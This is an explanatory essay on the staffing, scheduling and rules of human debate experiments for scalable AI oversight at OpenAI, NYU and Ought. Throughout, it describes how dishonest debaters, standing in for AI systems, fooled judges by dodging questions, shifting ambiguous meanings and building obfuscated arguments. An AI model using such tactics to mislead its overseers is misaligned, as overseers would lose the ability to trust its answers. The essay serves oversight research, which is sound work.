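# How live human debate experiments for AI oversight were staffed, scheduled and run

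## What a human debate experiment is and what it needs

A human debate experiment is a study in which two people who know the answer to a question argue over it in front of a third who does not. The honest debater defends the correct answer, and the dishonest debater defends a wrong one. The third person, the judge, reads what both write and decides which answer is true. The AI company OpenAI ran debates of this kind in 2019 and 2020, and researchers at New York University (NYU) did so in 2023. The debaters stand in for AI systems, since the researchers ultimately envision two AI systems arguing before a human judge.

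Developers train AI systems by having people rate their answers and pushing the systems towards answers that earn good ratings. This works as long as the people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Writeup*, their account of OpenAI's work in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this training to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which gives the physicist little reason to be careful, or even right. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot check unaided.

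### The debate proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI systems. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the side that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and each system aims only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

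"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks, Alice has no reply, and Bali wins. The judge has decided without weighing beaches, flight times or the weather in February. All the possible arguments and counterarguments form a tree too large for a person to read, and a debate follows one path through it. But if both sides are strong and each picks its best line, the result is evidence about the rest of the tree, just as a single game of Go between two professionals gives an amateur some idea of which is the better player.

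Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the work they take. They replace the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If an expert gives it a solution x to check, it can settle those in NP, where the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) true. With two opposed experts, the condition becomes "there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ ...". If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

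Counting the primes below some huge number shows how this works. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtracting gives her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number. Irving and colleagues say this is only an analogy. Human judges are not programs, and neither people nor trained models play perfectly.

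The judge also needs evidence to check that neither side can fake. For example, a debate about whether a coin came up heads is no use if the coin stays hidden. When the material is too large for the judge to read, Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small pieces of it, which must be genuine. They also expected human time to be a bottleneck, and suggested training a model to predict the judges' verdicts so that most debates would need no person. Such a model is useful only if the human verdicts it learns from are reliable.

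### Why people took the place of the machines

In 2019 no AI system could hold a debate in ordinary language, so nobody could test debate by putting two systems in front of a judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed experiments with two human debaters, one human judge and no machine learning. They compare this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a person plays the part of the machine, except that here the substitution isn't secret. In the OpenAI post announcing the paper, they said that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

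Irving and Askell argued that much of the doubt about debate concerns the judge. Debate might lead judges to answers far beyond what they could work out alone if they can follow an argument and drop a bias once somebody points it out, but it would make matters worse if they enjoy having a bias confirmed and reward whichever debater confirms it. Irving and Askell suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two cases, and they did not know which side people fall on. Experiments with people could begin at once, and finding a failure early would leave time to change course.

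A human debate experiment tests whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If the experimenters pick debaters at random, honesty may win only because the dishonest debaters lack practice. So they must first train debaters, let them practise against each other and perhaps keep only those who win, and they may have to repeat this when they change the task. Even then, there might be a better dishonest strategy that nobody involved has thought of. This seems to be the most serious weakness of the approach. Irving and Askell raise it themselves, noting that people may lie badly because they lack practice or dislike lying, while a trained AI system may have no such trouble.

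"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" points out that experts in a field know things the judge does not, but that few outside law, politics and philosophy have practice in building a coherent but misleading story. Experts are also expensive, so the paper suggests counting knowledge of hobbies, local customs or sports as expertise too. For judges, it draws on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and showed that brief training helped. The hope is that researchers could find or train similarly skilled "superjudges". If debate ever became a way of training very capable AI, the paper does not rule out a need for thousands to tens of thousands of people.

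They give nine criteria for the questions. The experimenters must know the true answer independently of the debate, and the false answer must be plausible. The debaters must know more than the judge. A full proof must be too long for one debater to write out, but the judge must be able to check some facts. The debaters' manner should not reveal which of them is lying. There must be enough questions, debaters and judges for statistical analysis. Ideally, the task should also test a known human bias and resemble real work. They admit that some of these criteria conflict, since a judge can often guess the answer to a question that has a firm, known answer.

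Two of the criteria shaped the practical arrangements of later studies. The first is the ban on "tells", such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make up a lie. Irving and Askell describe a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal a single pixel. A judge can ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people find it hard to lie quickly. The second is the need for checkable facts. In Irving and Askell's informal expert debates, each debater was allowed one sentence from Wikipedia for this purpose.

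The researchers also learned from those expert debates that the judge has to be able to speak. In one debate, on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question, and the honest debater did not correct the misunderstanding because they didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout. They then showed the finished transcript, capped at 3,000 words, to more judges, who could not be influenced by facial expressions, and asked them to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on it.

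It took some years before language models could replace human debaters. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on NYU's research, Bowman (2023) was still citing the unreliability of language models as the reason the work had begun with humans.

### Two ways to make an expertise gap

The expertise gap is the knowledge or ability that the debaters have and the judge lacks. Researchers have created this gap in two main ways, each with its own source of questions.

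The first is to use a subject that the judge does not understand. OpenAI's team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require a firm grasp of concepts but little calculation. In the example that Barnes and colleagues give, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble adds almost no weight, so the meltwater just fills the space that the ice took up below the surface. But a debater can make "it falls" sound sensible by saying that the bubble took up room under water, and that this room disappears when the air escapes. Many laypeople would struggle to explain what is wrong with that argument.

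Good questions for these experiments are scarce. Barnes and colleagues wanted problems that attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right, with no single argument that settles the answer. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what happens, but none of the debaters could explain why. Several other questions seemed promising, but when someone tried to build the dishonest case, it turned out to be reasonable.

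The second way is to have the debaters, but not the judge, read a text. This is a hidden-information debate (the NYU researchers write "information-asymmetric"). The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built from texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. They hired 22 writers to compose multiple-choice questions with four options each. Five people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 seconds to choose an answer. Other people read the whole text and answered without a time limit. The "hard" half of the dataset, 3,360 of 6,737 questions, consists of those that most of the hurried group got wrong. The whole process cost $9.10 per question.

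Even people who have read the full text don't always agree with the "known" answer. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers with the full text, the majority vote of three readers matched the official answer on only 89.1% of the hard questions. A judge who relies on such readers can't be expected to do much better.

It is also unclear how much of a story the QuALITY questions draw on. *L-Eval* (2023), a later test of language models on long texts, examined 202 of them and found that most could be answered from extracted paragraphs alone. That fits the ratings of the original readers, who marked about four-fifths of hard questions as needing at least a long paragraph or two, but only about a quarter as needing a third of the text or more. A debate over a question that depends on one passage may end as soon as the honest debater quotes it.

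Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, their paper on the NYU debates, that fiction has one great advantage, which is that general knowledge doesn't help with an invented story. The drawback is that the judge lacks only access to the story, not the ability to understand it, and every quotation reveals a little more of it. Bowman notes that in a long enough debate, the judge would end up reading the whole story.

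### One session, and what it takes

One QuALITY question that *L-Eval* reprints is why a character called Syme accepted a mission with Tate. The correct answer is that he expected to collect a reward along the way, and one of the wrong answers is that he needed a way back to Earth. In a debate on this question, Ana might defend the correct answer and Ben the wrong one, with Carla as the judge. A session is one complete debate, from the question to the judge's final decision.

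Ana and Ben have read the story, which takes 20 to 45 minutes by Bowman's estimate. Carla has seen only the question and the two answers. In the turn order Michael and colleagues used, she first writes down how likely she thinks each answer is, which will be close to 50–50. Ana and Ben then write their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. Both may include verified quotes, which the software guarantees are word for word from the story. Ben therefore can't invent a line in which Syme complains of being stranded, but he can quote a real one and leave out the sentence after it.

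Carla reads both statements, revises her probabilities and perhaps asks Ben whether Syme had any other way home. That completes a round, which consists of one speech from each debater and then the judge's response. She can ask for another round, which slightly lowers her score, or stop. When she stops, her latest probabilities count as her decision, and all three see the correct answer.

For this to happen, the experimenters need:

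- A question with a known answer that the judge cannot guess, and a wrong answer that somebody can defend.
- Two prepared debaters, who have read the story or worked through the physics. One of them must be able to argue well for something false.
- A judge who has not seen the material and will not look it up. The QuALITY stories are on the web, so the judge has to stay off it.
- Software that passes the turns along, checks the quotes and records the probabilities. In the NYU design it also held back each debater's speech until both were in, because the dishonest debater often took longer and the delay could have given them away.
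- Hours when all three can work. A debate of three rounds changes hands eight times. If everybody is at a computer, each wait is a matter of minutes, but if each person looks in once a day the same debate can take a week.

Researchers also need something to compare debate with, such as a consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert, the consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half of the time. Carla might face Ben alone, with nobody to tell her what he has left out and no way of knowing beforehand whether he is lying. A consultancy is easier to schedule because it takes two people instead of three, but it still needs a fresh judge.

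The need for a fresh judge limits how many sessions a story can supply. Once Carla has learned why Syme took the mission, she can never judge that question again, in a debate or in a consultancy, so comparing the two methods on the same question takes two different judges. Because the quotes have also shown her parts of the plot that may bear on other questions about the story, Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. Ana and Ben have read the story, so they cannot judge any of its questions, although they can debate as many as they like. If two people in a group of ten have read a story, it can supply at most eight judged sessions, however many questions it has.

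## OpenAI's in-house trials: people, pay and judge hours

A small group at OpenAI called Reflection-Humans ran the company's debates in the second half of 2019. Its main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. They brought in contractors to take part, four of whom Barnes and colleagues thank by name: David Jones, Erol Akbaba, Alex Deam and Chris Painter. Over six months the group tried several kinds of question, pools of judges and sets of rules, rather than running one experiment with a fixed design. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for his podcast *AXRP*, Barnes said that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work, and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models.

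### Transcripts for crowd workers

The first plan resembled an ordinary psychology experiment. Two debaters would take turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters (around 60 words). The researchers would then collect a large number of verdicts on the transcripts from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments.

They meant to compare the accuracy of these verdicts with two baselines. The easier one to beat was the judges' accuracy before they had seen any information. The harder one was their accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the correct or the incorrect answer. If debate beats only the easier baseline, the judges have learned something, but perhaps no more than they would have learned from one advocate. The harder baseline is close to a consultancy, except that the judge can't ask the expert anything.

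This arrangement is easy to schedule because only the two debaters have to be available at the same time, and the judges can read the transcript whenever they like. It also makes verdicts easy to collect, since one debate can go to a hundred judges. But those verdicts are mostly evidence about that one transcript. If the dishonest debater happened to argue poorly in it, the verdicts would overstate how well debate works.

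Barnes and colleagues came to doubt that verdicts from Mechanical Turk workers would be very useful. These workers try to finish each task as fast as possible, and the researchers worried that this would spoil the data even if they screened for clever workers. When a hurried worker picks the wrong answer, nobody can tell whether the debate misled them or they skimmed it. The researchers also suspected that judges and debaters needed to talk to each other, as Irving and Askell had found in their informal expert debates, and judges can't do that when they are given a finished transcript.

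After the trouble with Mechanical Turk, OpenAI switched to very able, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably. This result matters more than the earlier trouble because it suggests that careless reading wasn't the main problem. If it had been, an hour of careful reading should have helped a lot.

Dishonest debaters could get away with evading questions. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand, then asked the honest debater a new question. A judge who knows no physics can't tell this from a sincere request for clarification, and more time does not help much. Barnes made the same point to Filan. If two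 physicists each tell a layperson that the other's argument contains a flaw, the layperson can't know which flaw to look into, however closely they listen.

### A small pool and a loop

By the last quarter of 2019 the group had largely stopped using outside participants and was testing its rules internally. Barnes and colleagues explain that the rules still had many failures that were easy to find. Finding them did not require several hundred people.

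The group ran debates in repeated cycles, checking each time whether they worked. If they failed, the researchers tried to define the problem using examples from the debates or a theoretical description. They then designed a mechanism to address it, added it to the rules in a form people could play, and ran more debates. If the debates worked reliably, the group planned to try harder to break them by running more of them, choosing harder questions, asking people inside and outside OpenAI to attack the rules, or offering a bounty.

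One iteration of this loop can take a single person and no judge. In a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far, Barnes played both debaters herself. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that the dishonest argument, which relied on Bernoulli's principle about pressure in moving fluids, was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw. This was an early case of what the group later called an obfuscated argument, one with an error that neither debater can locate.

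Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes similar trouble with a larger pool of participants. In experiments at Ought, a non-profit research organisation, a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to work out what a music review said by questioning two experts, one honest and one malicious. Each question went to a new judge, who chose between the experts' answers and could ask further questions. One of the resulting trees of questions ran for over two months without reaching a verdict. By then it held 42 subquestions, and 22 people had worked on 195 assignments. Barnes told Filan that one reason to prefer debate is that it needs fewer people. A tree with 30 questions needs 30 people, because nobody in it may see the whole context, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge.

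Ought had also expected good strategies to emerge on their own as more people played to win. Few did, and those often suited only that particular game. Ought's staff concluded that a few people had to spend concentrated time on the problem, "not intermittent time here and there", and decided to develop strategies in-house. OpenAI worked in a similar way, but the two groups probably influenced each other rather than reaching this approach independently. Barnes and Ouyang were giving Ought regular feedback, Christiano had helped to devise one of its strategies, and Akbaba's name appears in both organisations' accounts.

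An earlier progress update, Ought (2018), describes "exploratory experiments", which were meant to improve the apps, strategies and choice of questions, not to provide substantial evidence for or against the method. Ought had run seven in two months, each lasting an hour, with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They took about 50 hours of participants' time in total.

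OpenAI's trials were exploratory in this sense, but I would not say that they gave no evidence.

If a dishonest debater wins on a question that the honest debater understands, either someone made a mistake or the rules have a loophole, and the researchers can read the transcript and rerun the debate to find out which. A few debates can therefore show that a rule fails and how it fails.

An honest win is much weaker evidence, since the dishonest debater may not have thought of the right trick. Filan asked Barnes how anybody could be confident that a set of rules would hold up against powerful AI systems. Barnes did not expect strong assurance, but she hoped to do somewhat better than "humans tried to break it and they couldn't" by finding principled reasons why the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategy.

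### Ninety per cent in ten minutes

The group also changed its definition of success, which now required judges to identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Barnes and colleagues added a less formal condition that the experimenters and participants should feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

The high threshold comes from the theory. In the formal model of debate, the honest side can always steer towards the flaw in the other side's argument, so honesty should win nearly every time. A comparison with baselines can show an improvement even when accuracy is far below that level. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' verdicts after a debate with their own prior beliefs, which is the easier of OpenAI's two comparisons. In one of its results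 for human judges, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The gain is statistically significant (p = .028), but the debate format fails by OpenAI's standard because judges were still wrong 42% of the time.

Barnes and colleagues also say that a threshold is much quicker to test. The following calculation, which is the author's own and not OpenAI's, gives an idea of how much quicker. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time after a single explanation and 70% of the time after a debate. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

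(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

independent judgements in each condition, or about 700 altogether. At 10 minutes each, that is almost 120 hours of judging.

Suppose the experimenter only wants to know whether the same debate format falls short of 90%, and rejects it if judges get 6 or more of 25 debates wrong. A format that achieves 90% would fail this test about 3% of the time, and one that achieves 70% would fail about 81% of the time. The test takes a little over four hours of judging. The figures for real studies are of a similar order. Michael and colleagues needed 250 sessions with human experts to distinguish two methods that differed by ten percentage points.

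The saving applies only to bad rules. To show with the same confidence that a format is more than 90% accurate, an experimenter needs 29 correct verdicts in a row, or 46 verdicts with a single mistake. The count restarts each time the researchers change the rules, because the earlier debates tested a different game, so a loop like OpenAI's can't produce an accuracy rate. Barnes and colleagues state their target but don't report how many debates were won and lost against it.

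Later researchers kept developing the design separate from measuring accuracy. Before the main human experiment in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which had AI debaters, the researchers spent five weeks on seven smaller experiments and collected 2,362 judgements. They changed the prompts, word limits and debater models as they went. They then fixed the design and measured accuracy on separate questions. OpenAI's group never reached a point where it made sense to fix the design.

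### Questions that suit a debate

The researchers tried questions about hidden texts, with judges who saw only limited quotes, before they settled on *Thinking Physics*. They preferred physics because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts. Even within one book, though, most of the work lay in choosing the right problems. Barnes and colleagues arrived at six criteria:

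1. Smart, attentive judges often get the question wrong, and debaters reliably get it right.
2. The experimenters can understand the problem fairly well.
3. No simple argument settles the matter at once.
4. The problem does not need much formal mathematics.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have observed what happens.
6. Anyone who understands the problem will see that there is clearly one right answer.

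If a question doesn't meet the first criterion, a correct verdict shows nothing about the debate. The second criterion is hard to meet alongside the first, because a problem that baffles clever judges may baffle the experimenters too. But the experimenters can't diagnose a failure unless they follow which claims are true and how they support each other. Unlike the judges, they can read the answer, discuss it and spend time learning the physics. The group included the fourth criterion because they were fairly confident that debate would work for formal mathematics and were more interested in less exact reasoning.

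The slinky question did not meet the fifth criterion because its debaters had only videos as evidence, and an opponent cannot break "I have seen it" down into parts to dispute. Barnes and colleagues did not think debate had to work in such a case, so they would have learned little from a failure there.

The questions with a reasonable dishonest case broke the sixth because they were underspecified, which is harder to spot in advance. In the question about the two pipes, for example, Barnes was confident of the answer for a world without friction, but thought that friction or other energy loss in real pipes might support the opposite answer. Two debaters who make different assumptions about friction can both be right, and the judge then learns nothing from which of them argues better.

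The group hoped to fix many such questions by rewording them. By the end of 2020 it had also added a fourth person to the debate, whom Barnes and Christiano call the question-definer in *Debate update* (December 2020). The debaters could ask the question-definer what the wording of the problem meant, and the answers were final. The question-definer knew about as much physics as a judge, could read other problems from the same set to see which simplifications were usual, and saw neither the debate nor the answer to the problem. This keeps disputes about wording out of the debate, but each session needs one more suitable person.

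### Recruiting outsiders in 2020

A small in-house pool also runs out of judges. Each person can judge each question only once, and the group had only a few questions it was really happy with. This may be partly why the group went back to crowd workers in 2020.

Barnes and Christiano report that workers from Positly, an online service for recruiting study participants, gave poor judgements, at least partly because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The researchers therefore wrote a short screening test. To pass, an applicant had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second condition protected the expertise gap, because a person who finds the easy problems easy may be able to solve the debate question alone. The test could not prevent accepted judges from losing interest later.

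Judges who passed the selection had 5 minutes to judge the final round of a debate, compared with the hour that able judges had spent in 2019. But under the new structured rules, the debaters narrowed their dispute to one small claim before the judge decided, so the judge no longer had to weigh everything both sides had written.

On 19 August 2020 Barnes posted a call for debaters, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. It offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least 5 hours a week over at least two months. That comes to a little over 40 hours, or about $1,300, for each debater. They needed training because Barnes expected honest debaters to win only if they understood the answer and had practised the honest strategy a bit.

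The call offered dishonest debaters no pay, although Barnes asked people to tell her if they would take part only for pay or prizes. She wanted volunteers who were good at physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. Outside the debates, they also had to be helpful in working out the rules of the test. The questions were mostly harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus a few puzzles about probability and statistics. Volunteers needed to be free during the day in Pacific time, which is evening in Europe.

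The debates took place in a web interface that Barnes called "slightly janky". William Saunders, who had joined Ought in 2019, built the version in use at the end of 2020. Barnes planned to begin with a few volunteers because she expected them to find holes in the test procedure unrelated to debate itself. If the debate rules still worked after the group fixed those holes, it would bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

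Inviting outsiders was a sensible response to an obvious weakness of the in-house trials, in which the same people wrote the rules, debated under them and decided whether they had worked. But the two sides were unevenly matched, because a paid honest debater with weeks of practice would face an unpaid newcomer still learning a complicated set of rules. An honest win would therefore be much less impressive than a dishonest one.

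The roles of participant and researcher also continued to overlap. Barnes and Christiano name Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez as people who took part in many debates and helped think through the problems. Painter had already been a contractor in 2019. Barnes and Christiano also thank other contractors, including Adam Scherlis, Kevin Liu, Rohan Kapoor and Kunal Sharda. People who know the rules this well are good at finding flaws in them, but their debates can't show how the rules would work for people new to them.

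In her interview with Filan, Barnes called the finding "really not very solid". The group had written a number of obfuscated arguments, "eyeballed them" and become convinced enough to move on. She wanted somebody to test the finding properly, but thought a negative result with people might not settle much, since people don't usually think in this way and a trained AI system might become far better at it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still describes obfuscated arguments as an open problem and calls for more experiments with human judges.

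She told Filan that in one sense the detailed rules had been "basically totally irrelevant". The rules helped the group sort problems. When a debate went wrong, the group changed the rules and tried again, and if no change helped, they concluded that the problem was deep.

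## Making OpenAI's debate rules playable by people

Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's free-text debates had other ways to get by besides dodging questions. Barnes and colleagues found that judges lost track of which objections a debater had answered. Both sides tended to reword their most convincing point instead of narrowing the disagreement. The dishonest debater could also control how everyone saw the problem by breaking it down in an unhelpful way, then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who spent the whole debate attacking this argument seemed to do worse than those who built their own.

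### Claims, objections and one dispute at a time

The group replaced free text with structured rounds. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. The whole argument, including the claim or objection it supports, can be at most 250 characters long (about 40 words).
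2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time. They can object to particular claims or to the way the claims fit together. They can raise any number of objections, but these must fit into 250 characters altogether.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections to their argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument. By challenging one, a debater accepts that the whole debate may turn on it.
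4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenged objection is left, or the debate reaches a fixed number of rounds, the judge decides who won the last round. That debater wins the whole debate.

Debaters write at the same time, so neither gains an advantage by going first or last, and each has to build an argument as well as attack one. The character limits keep the two arguments and two sets of objections in each round to at most 1,000 characters, or about 170 words, which is short enough for a judge who has ten minutes.

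Somebody has to choose the objection in step 4. At first the group gave this choice to the dishonest debater, to test the rules under the worst conditions. Choosing at random between the two debaters' preferences meant that a dishonest debater could return to the same question each time their choice came up, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could settle. By the end of 2020 debaters had to give up a small part of their score to choose. Barnes explained to Filan that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them all on reaching it, while a dishonest debater who gives up points to search an honest argument will find no mistake.

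Judges were also told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so anything both sides accepted counted as true and a debater proven to have lied lost. If the debaters had conceded every objection, the judge was to assume that the objections were probably valid. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that this last instruction was wrong, because debaters also concede for tactical reasons. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance of success, and the honest debater may find it safer to concede the objection than to stake the debate on it.

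To deal with true claims that mislead when put together, Barnes and Christiano also added a standing question to each round: which answer is better, given everything both sides have said? An honest debater could take the debate to that question and explain what was misleading. The debaters also had to state probabilities, and scoring them on wins alone would have rewarded overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, but the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater will look better 98% of the time. With a logarithmic score, they gain ln(0.9999/0.98) ≈ 0.02 when the claim is true but lose ln(0.02/0.0001) ≈ 5.3 when it is false, so overconfidence lowers their average score. The scoring rule is sound, but the debaters now had to estimate probabilities and manage a budget while arguing about physics in 40 words.

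### The trouble with short statements

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rounds with the prime-counting game, this time for the primes up to 20. There are 8, but the dishonest debater says 9. In the next round, they claim there are 5 primes up to 10 instead of 4, and in the last, they claim there are 2 primes "between 5 and 10" instead of 1. The last claim is true if "between 5 and 10" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice, because it is also one of the primes up to 5. If the phrase excludes 5, the claim is false. A debater who can wait to choose a meaning until they know which part is under attack can defend either part.

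The same thing happened in a real debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does push aside more water, but the water need not rise, because the air no longer takes up room below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, pushing aside more water would make the water rise, but they don't push aside more. When the honest debater attacked one half of the argument, the dishonest debater used the meaning that made that half true.

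The honest debater could try to explain this to the judge. But the explanation Barnes and colleagues suggest is 222 characters long, nearly the whole allowance for objections, and they report that such explanations didn't work reliably. Asking what the other side means also uses up characters, and one answer may not be enough. "Displacement" could refer to the ice below the waterline or to all the water the iceberg's weight pushes aside, and "weight" has more than one meaning too. The judge can't simply rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater with 250 characters will be ambiguous as well.

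Text references saved some of this space. A debater could number a piece of text by writing {some text}=(3), and then use the number in a sentence such as "(3) implies (4) displaces more water than (5)". Debaters could restate the text by writing (3)="some text", and the judge could trust that it matched the original. Like a verified quote, a reference guaranteed the wording but not the meaning, so an ambiguous phrase remained ambiguous when debaters referred to it by number.

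Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need. This was impossible because a debate can branch in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater that doesn't know what has happened since, which the group called cross-examination.

Under the rule, instead of making an argument, a debater can ask a question about something the opponent wrote earlier. A copy of the opponent, made just after they wrote the passage, answers. The question and the answer can each be at most 200 characters long. The debater can ask perhaps ten times, outside the main debate, and show the judge only the exchange with the answer they like best.

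In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning:

- If it says that only the ice counts, the honest debater attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- If it says that the air counts too, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air escapes instead of sinking.
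- If its answers vary, the honest debater asks until two of them conflict and shows the judge both.
- If it won't answer, the honest debater can rephrase the question and, if that fails, show the judge the refusal.

Barnes and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the rule. The original debate game can't handle an argument whose steps contain more detail than the transcript can hold, because the honest debater can't tell which version of the details the opponent has in mind. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask for one detail at a time from a copy of the opponent that can't adjust its answer. In the complexity analogy, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that can be checked in exponential time. They also found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but don't report how often it changed a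 result.

### Two substitutes for copying a person

An AI system can be saved and questioned later, but a person can't, so Barnes and colleagues designed two games meant to give human debaters the same incentives.

In good-faith backtracking, the debaters go back and replay part of the debate. Suppose Ana is the honest debater and Ben the dishonest one, and they are in the fourth round of the iceberg debate:

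1. Ana asks Ben what he meant by "the iceberg" in the first round, and his answer surprises her.
2. They return to the first round, and Ben confirms the answer that he will stand by.
3. They replay the debate from there. Ana can make different objections now that she knows what he meant.
4. If another answer surprises one of them, they go back again. They finish when they get through the debate without a surprise.

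By then each debater can predict the other's answer to every question they want to use, which has the same effect as making both commit to their answers at the start.

This needs no extra people, but it can need many extra rounds. Suppose every round contains one surprise, which is discovered only at the end of the debate that follows. The players must then play each round, and everything after it, twice. If T(d) is the number of rounds they play in a debate of d rounds, then T(d) = 2 × (1 + T(d − 1)), with T(0) = 0. A debate of two rounds takes 6 rounds of play, and a debate of four rounds takes 30. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the game may take exponentially long, but say it can finish quickly if both players follow the spirit of the rules. The judge doesn't have to sit through the replays, but the two debaters must stay available for an unknown length of time.

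Barnes and Christiano advise debaters to tell each other as much as possible beforehand about how they will answer. This saves replays, but it requires cooperation from a dishonest debater who is supposed to be trying everything to win. The rules also rely on good faith to stop a losing debater from going back repeatedly to keep the debate from ending. Barnes and colleagues considered this reliance acceptable because an AI system really can be copied. But the dishonest strategies that worried them also include delay, confusion and forcing a draw, which a human debate played in good faith can't test.

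The other substitute uses two teams of two. Ana's partner is Amir, and Ben's is Bea:

1. Amir and Bea leave the room. Ana and Ben debate, and write notes on what they mean that both of them can read but the judge can't.
2. Ana suspects that Ben has changed what he means to suit the later debate, and challenges one of his answers.
3. Bea reads the debate and the notes only up to the passage in question. She then answers the same question.
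4. Amir reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer is Bea's. If he is right, Ana's team wins.

If Ben has been consistent, the two answers should look similar, so Amir can only guess. If Ben has shifted his meaning, Bea's answer will probably differ from his in a way Amir can recognise.

Nobody has to replay a round, but each session needs five people instead of three, or six with the question-definer role that the group added in 2020. Amir and Bea have to understand the physics as well as their partners do, and they may spend the session waiting for a challenge that nobody makes. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version and expected to have to fix some problems.

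Readers pointed out several flaws in this rule in the comments under the write-up. The most serious is that Amir has a 50% chance of being right even if he guesses blindly. A team that thinks it has less than an even chance of convincing the judge should therefore make a challenge, even if nobody has changed their meaning and a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw, and I think that is fair, because the rule gives a dishonest team that is losing an even chance of winning.

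Commenters also asked what should happen if the two answers are identical or differ only in style. If a challenge that ends this way has no effect and the debate continues, Ana still benefits, because Amir has now read the whole debate and can help her. If each debate allows only one challenge, the dishonest team can use it early to keep the honest team from using it.

One reader proposed having Ben and Bea answer a yes-or-no question, with Ana winning outright if they disagree, so that the challenge no longer needs Amir. But Ana could ask something so obscure that even two honest partners would probably disagree, or Ben and Bea could agree to say "yes" to everything. Another reader suggested reversing the question at random for one of them, which would defeat the always-yes strategy unless they could detect the reversal.

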